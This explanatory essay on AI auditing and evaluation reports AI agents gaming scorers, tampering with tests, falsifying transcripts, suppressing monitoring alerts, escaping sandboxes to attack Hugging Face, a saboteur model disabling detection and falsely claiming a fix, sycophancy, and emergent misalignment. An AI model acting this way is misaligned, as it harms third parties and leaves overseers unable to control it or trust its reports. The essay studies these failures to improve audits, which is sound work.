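A realistic audit is useful only if it can find misbehaviour. To test that, researchers train a model to have a known problem and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. In early 2025 Anthropic ran the first of these "auditing games" with human auditors. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training, and had been trained to hide this goal. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

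People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Software agents can start afresh any number of times. In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which tested three:

- An investigator, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings, found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigators, the rate rose to 42%.
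- An evaluation builder received a description of a behaviour and had to write a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- A red-teaming agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The investigator's results may be too favourable, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the investigator. But some successes carried over to real models. The red-teaming agent found several behaviours that Anthropic then described in its report on Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss".

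### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it uses before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. When asked to fix a crashing program that monitored AI models for misbehaviour, one of them switched off the detection and reported that the problem was fixed. The researchers mixed these models with two harmless ones and gave all five to an auditor who did not know which was which.

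Anthropic's own version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 seeds. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, a researcher, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly identified all five models within two hours. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

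The automated audit's judge almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts, but the warnings were lost when the system averaged the scores and summarised the summaries. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the others score 2, for example, the average is 2.04, which is too close to 2 to stand out. The harmless models also behaved somewhat erratically, which made the saboteurs even harder to tell apart from them. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone if they had been compared with the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was better behaved.

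A report that gives only average scores can therefore omit the audit's most important finding. A developer could avoid this with little effort by having someone read the worst transcripts, as Anthropic does. The test was easy in other respects, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to behave well in tests.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger collection, with 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, another secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third praises the work of Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

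Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, those trained on documents confessed in about 51% of attempts, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The researchers therefore used two methods to train them not to confess. The milder method showed the model good denials, and the stronger one also penalised its earlier confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

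The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It could always chat with the target, and it usually had one other tool. It ended each audit by submitting up to ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
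|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the target adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of openings for the target to continue as its own answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools work by getting the target to write something other than a normal reply. A model that has learned to deny its secret in assistant replies may still include it when continuing ordinary text. For each tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the investigator did not have to write them.

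Tools that examine a model's internal workings did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on the models with stronger training against confession. Access to a model's internals has therefore not yet given auditors a clear advantage, although the July 2025 investigator needed it to win the auditing game.

Petri's 30.9% comes from its first version, run with a small auditor model and mostly with seeds about sabotage and similar high-stakes situations, so it doesn't measure how many problems Petri finds. A seed about sabotage is unlikely to reveal that a model invents references. This is the old problem of "No Check = No Bug", though it is less severe here because the judge can notice things outside the seed's subject. For models that deferred to mistaken users, the investigator identified the behavior in 41 of 64 runs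 with Petri's results and 17 without them. For models that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri's results and 60 without them.

### Good evidence that does not help

The second comparison is odd because an investigator with Petri's results could still do everything that one without them could. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator stopped searching independently after reading Petri's summaries. It questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation.

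Other tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue plain text one piece at a time, it never did. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the planted behaviour, which was growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but investigators reported it as flattery. A tool's success when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help an agent. Coverity's developers had a similar problem with human users, and removed working checks because users could not follow the explanations.

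Wrong accusations are harder to count. If an investigator makes ten different guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, at least nine do not match it, and AuditBench does not penalise those. Some of the nine may still be true, because the original model had faults of its own. But a developer who received ten accusations would have to check them all, and the published success rates don't show how much work that would take. The honesty adjustment did worst partly because it made targets falsely report misbehaviour, which the investigator then pursued. Bowman's test is more encouraging, since he accused neither of the harmless models, but two models are too few to estimate a rate of false accusations.

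*ANCHOR*, published in July 2026, reports that auditors underestimate risk when they refuse to play a malicious user or play one weakly.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Tools that found around 80% of simple flaws planted in software did far worse on realistic ones. AuditBench gives reason to expect a similar gap in AI audits, because investigators' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with models trained on documents and mildly trained against confession, but on 22.2% with models trained on conversations and strongly trained against confession, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

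The best tool's advantage came mostly from models whose behaviour was planted by training on documents that describe it. A model recently trained on thousands of these documents tends to produce similar ones when it continues plain text. If a behaviour emerged gradually during ordinary training, the model would have no such documents to reproduce. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that such narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

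In other ways the planted behaviours may be harder to find than ordinary faults. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults, and many faults that arise in training are easy to see. The researchers found one by accident when a mistake in the training data taught some of the first AuditBench models to finish their answer and then write the user's next message as well. This appeared in about a fifth of the investigation transcripts they checked, and they had to correct the data and retrain the models. Behaviour this frequent is easy to catch once someone looks for it. A model that misbehaved rarely, or only when it believed nobody was testing it, would be harder to catch. None of the models with planted behaviours had learned to recognise an audit.

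Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training methods produces problems most like those of future models, and they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways. Their results are good evidence about which tools help, at least with a small investigator, but much weaker evidence about what share of a new model's real faults an audit would find, because researchers have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue to supply natural examples.

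Audits could instead be tested on behaviours that developers discover in real use. Moonshot had reported that its coding model, Kimi K3, was sometimes too proactive. In the continuation audits, Kimi K3 kept getting around a protection on a file even after written project instructions had forbidden it, while the other two models stopped. The audit thus found a tendency consistent with Moonshot's report, in a model that nobody had altered for the test.

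## Dangerous-capability tests and the July 2026 break-in

Dangerous-capability evaluations are often easier to score than alignment audits, because a program can check the outcome of many tasks. Developers use the results to decide how tightly to guard a model and whether to release it. In July 2026 one of these tests, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, led to a real attack on another company.

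### From tasks to safeguards

Developers usually build a test suite from several kinds of task. Question sets are the quickest to run because a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, but a model that knows the facts may still be unable to apply them. Simulated networks are more realistic. Testers connect several practice computers, leave weaknesses in them, and record how far the model gets towards a target such as a database. Long agent tasks give the model tools and plenty of time to work on one hard problem.

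ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks. In each, the model receives software with a specified vulnerability and has to write an attack that lets it retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that serves as proof of the break-in.

A test suite needs a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. The developer infers from the scores whether the model could do the harm that the threshold describes. That inference is often the weakest part of the process, because the tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might attempt.

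OpenAI's assessment of its model GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

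Neither condition includes a score, so somebody has to judge whether success on the tests is enough to count as success on "many" real systems. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company based this on expert assessments as well as test results. By 3 September it was certain. In Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to reach that level. As a result, OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

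By late August, OpenAI had already tightened its controls to require monitoring whenever a model of Astra's class used tools, because such models might be Critical. This is a sensible response to uncertain results, since it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

### What a low score leaves open

A failure proves less than a success, partly because the tester may have stopped too soon. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. A tester who tries five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Even ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts would narrow that range, but only for the tools and instructions tested.

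Scanners have a similar problem, as Skipfish's large improvement after configuration showed. A clean scan and a low capability score both depend on how hard the testers tried, which a reader can't tell from the result alone.

A model might also fail on purpose, for example because it recognises a test. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions from METR made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

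### Tests that are too easy or impossible

A test suite is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure the differences between them. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. However, Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. Such a score is weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, but it removes a reason to believe the model falls short.

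Once a test suite is saturated, developers need harder tests or must rely more on judgment. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, even below that threshold, Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

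Some tasks may have the opposite fault of being impossible to solve. Before the July incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score only 78%. Testers who plant a flaw in a website know it is there to find, but it is harder to know whether an ExploitGym task can be solved, because a program can contain a real vulnerability that no attacker could exploit in practice.

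### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July after repairing an internal service that its agents had compromised. It was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

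Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

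The agents that began the collaboration had usually received an impossible task. Within about four hours of the first message, the group had found a general way to produce correct flags without completing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate or to tamper with the scorer. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. In the agents' recorded reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

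The check that worried them did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face investigated the intrusion and described it as an attempt to obtain answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists the search for answers as a main cause, but adds that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits that behaviour better. Some agents were looking for answers, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

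The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of its source code, and accessed five customers' datasets. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster in OpenAI's own systems. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' work was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier, as the company's reports make clear.

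| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
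| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The June alert was correct, and the people who investigated it linked it to agents exchanging messages. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant that was. Coverity's users had likewise dismissed true reports because they did not understand them.

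The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's safeguards, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that no important information was missing except where they said so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that some drafting choices reflected a concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, they relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Their estimates of what most of the agents under investigation were doing are therefore less certain than the basic sequence of events, which OpenAI's account also supports.

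### When a test causes harm

A carelessly run vulnerability scan can crash a fragile system, but the scanner sends only the kinds of probe its developers built into it. In a test like ExploitGym, the model has to devise its own attacks, and testers remove restrictions so that it performs as well as it can. Removing them makes a low score more informative but also makes the test more dangerous.

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. After the incident, the company also measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could reduce the rate of these attempts more than a hundredfold. A test with those protections would have been safer, but it might have underestimated what the models could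 do for someone who removed them.

Isolation and monitoring largely avoid this trade-off because they don't limit how hard a model works on its assigned task. Fixing the test would also help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible ones beforehand might have prevented much of the activity, although testers can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

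### Whether the scores still mean anything

OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent got it, so a recorded success did not prove that the agent could carry out the intended attack. Checking the outcome is usually more reliable than asking a judge to interpret a conversation, but only if the model can't reach that outcome another way.

Some failures were equally misleading. According to Greenblatt, agents recruited other "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs early and collect information about the scorer. Such failures reveal little about what those agents could have done. Other agents collaborated on the same task, so even a success without cheating might reflect a group's ability rather than one agent's. The earlier calculation about repeated attempts doesn't apply here because it assumes that the attempts are independent.

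A more thorough scorer could read the transcript to see how each agent got its answer, but agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings may concern different things, because Greenblatt found that agents had failed to alter the stored transcripts afterwards. Even so, testers can no longer assume that a transcript accurately records everything a capable agent did.

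The agents mostly tried to fool the scorer, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They often described their plans openly in their reasoning, which made the investigation much easier. A model that hid its intentions could have produced a score that nobody had an obvious reason to doubt.

The attack was evidence of ability that ExploitGym's scores did not capture. Agents found and used previously unknown flaws in another company's live systems without a person directing them. Hundreds of them acted as a group, though, so the attack shows less about what one agent could do alone.

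### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also temporarily slowed its testing.

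Before July, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It now requires such monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong in June, when staff let a suspicious run continue. However, frequent false alarms would make the rule burdensome, and Coverity's experience suggests that people would then look for reasons to dismiss alerts.

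OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Similarly, Coverity found Heartbleed with a byte-swap rule that engineers had written for that purpose. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' developers had not studied.

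ExploitGym now has a measure of how often models compromise infrastructure, which makes it an alignment audit as well as a capability test. OpenAI also plans to run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally. Checks made only before a public launch would have missed the research model that drove the attack, because it was never meant for release.

OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. This should make tests safer, but a model that learns to stop too readily might give up on tasks it could have solved, which would give testers another reason to distrust a low score.

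The thresholds are also under review. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also said that auditors need methods that do not depend only on reading a model's reasoning.

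### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

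OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major developers. That supports Pusateri's point about the industry, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

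Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the monitoring OpenAI now relies on needs protection from the models being monitored.

The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are correct, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have known about at most a third of the incidents.

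## GPT-4o's flattery and other failures that tests did not cover

ExploitGym measured a danger that OpenAI had decided to test for. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update's main fault was sycophancy, or trying too hard to please, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

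### How the update passed

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's answers with several reward signals, and the model learns to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. This change and several others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

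Before the launch, the results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, however, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it.

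The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault in training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, while Heartbleed had gone unnoticed for two years. But excessive flattery appears in ordinary conversations, where a great many people can see it, and a rare fault would probably have taken longer to notice.

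OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but had no test for it, much as a vulnerability scanner can lack a rule for a flaw its developers have already described. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but they had not turned that work into a launch test.

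Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the staff's misgivings. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong decision. However, in its account, it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that information, it is hard to know how much weight to give the next vague misgiving. A specific test would have made the decision much easier.

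OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. For some updates, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

One way testers now measure sycophancy is to ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again with a false answer attributed to an authority, and count how often the model switches to the false answer. This is easy to score, but many conversations where flattery does harm have no correct answer to check.

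Another approach is to examine real conversations. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A test of mostly factual questions could easily miss that difference. The figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, as they would with any automated judge.

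Developers can also plant sycophancy in a model to test their auditing tools, as AuditBench does. But "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and tests rank models differently depending on which they measure. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of different behaviours. So a developer can have a sycophancy test and still miss the kind that matters to its users.

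Asking users to be wary is unlikely to replace these tests. The Decoder describes a study in *Science* in which people read sycophantic answers about their personal conflicts. Telling them that an answer came from an AI did not protect their judgement from its influence.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or arguing that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

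Part of this was already known. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in grading to earn a passing score, on some tasks also did it on unrelated ones. But experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their paper found the jump from insecure code to general malice highly unexpected, which makes it the best example here of an unknown failure. Like Log4Shell, it combined a familiar element with an unforeseen consequence, so a tester in 2024 would have had little reason to ask a coding model about its views on humanity.

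Tests for flattery now exist. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, uses 101 of Petri's 173 default seeds and scores the results on 8 of Petri's 38 dimensions. The paper also adds simulated situations, including one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misalignment. The researchers chose dimensions on which models differ. This makes differences between models clearer, but a new form of misbehaviour might show up only on one of the other 30 dimensions.

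A short list of questions would be a poor test for emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, so a model may give alarming answers to some questions and normal answers to others. They used the model's internal activity before any narrow training to partly predict which questions would later get alarming answers, which might eventually help testers choose better questions.

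A company that customises a model with its own data may introduce a problem after the developer's audit, and would have to test the model again to find out.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own study, published in November 2026, concerns a failure that may not appear when an agent works alone. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade the agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told them to report any task they could not complete. The study counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

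When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the increase. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 44% of single Luna agents cheated when given that sentence and an empty record. A careful test of one agent could have found that part of the problem. In a later experiment with three models, a single accepted cheat had the largest effect on GPT-4.1, which otherwise rarely cheated.

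| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

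Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, and 82% cheated when it was labelled accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, 70% of agents shown an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The evidence on how long the habit lasts is mixed.

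A test of an isolated agent cannot measure this influence, but testers do not need a whole swarm. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and recorded how each agent responded. A developer could do the same with one agent and a prepared record. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. The study covers only programming problems with one faulty test and does not show how often a first cheat would arise in real use.

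This failure was known in general terms but mostly untested. Vaid cites three earlier studies from 2026 in which cheating spread between agents, and the July break-in had shown how much agents could do together. Anthropic had already included collusion between agents among the 70 seeds it added for Petri 2.0. But a collusion seed may not test for imitation, which did not require Vaid's agents to agree on anything.

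### Known behaviour in untested situations

In other failures, developers knew about the behaviour but had not tested the situation that brought it out. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that it had described milder forms of this behaviour before, but that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect anything this severe.

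OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff who used it saw failures that the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so tests designed for shorter tasks could miss what it did. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

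### Can an auditor notice what nobody specified?

A judge may detect a problem that is not in its rubric, which is the best reason to expect AI audits to miss fewer new failures than scanners did.

People still choose much of what to test, however. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios written by hand. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) devised situations in which an agent's failure would do harm. Petri then simulated them, and people read the transcripts. The study found models secretly changing code and helping users conceal fraud.

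The clearest discovery before a release is Claude 4's "spiritual bliss", which appears when two copies of the model talk to each other. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that Anthropic's red-teaming agent had instructions to look for concerning behaviour in general. The behaviour it found was more strange than dangerous, but it shows that an automated auditor can report something nobody had listed.

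*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour in six open models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Some patterns appeared in only 1% of responses to a prompt, so a person trying the prompt a few times would probably miss them. But the searches worked within broad categories of harm, and a judge scored each behaviour against a detailed rubric. The searches mostly found where known kinds of misbehaviour occur, which is a smaller achievement than finding a new kind.

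*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding misbehaviour without a list of what to look for. It groups similar actions by AI agents and highlights those that one model takes more often than other models do. A person then decides whether they are suspicious. In less than ten minutes, the researchers found that some models had been copying answers that the makers of a coding benchmark had accidentally left accessible. After the makers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50% to 19%.

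When the researchers showed a similar exploit to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it routine and identified the problem only after they told it what to look for. So an AI judge can miss a problem that nobody has specified. The tool would also miss a fault that every model shares equally, because that fault would not stand out.

OpenAI has also searched real conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to examine ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and explain what the model had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one example, a model promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress reports. This method works only after release, and it might have been slow to detect GPT-4o's flattery because many users enjoyed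 it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to find new kinds of misbehaviour before a model is released. They took real conversations with an older model, replaced its last answer with one from the new model, and ran an automated audit on the results. In a retrospective test, the audit found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI had not known when it released the model. This was one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about by the time of the test, and they call the result limited evidence. They also note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

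Open-ended searches also raise false alarms. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several simple methods that use a language model to look for patterns in another model's behaviour, including one based on AuditBench's method. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns these methods reported were false, which is more than Coverity's users would tolerate.

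The researchers then reserved half of each method's questions to the target model for checking that method's findings on fresh answers. This cut the share of false discoveries to roughly 10%, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. A new search procedure called DISCO, which adjusts the standard of proof to the number of patterns it has tested, recovered some of that loss.

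## Laws that require AI evaluations and audits

Developers chose to run most of the AI tests described so far. The European Union now expects companies to test their most advanced models, while California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm. Unlike the rules for payment card scans, these rules set no common pass mark and name no testing tool.

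### Tests under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most advanced models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed it.

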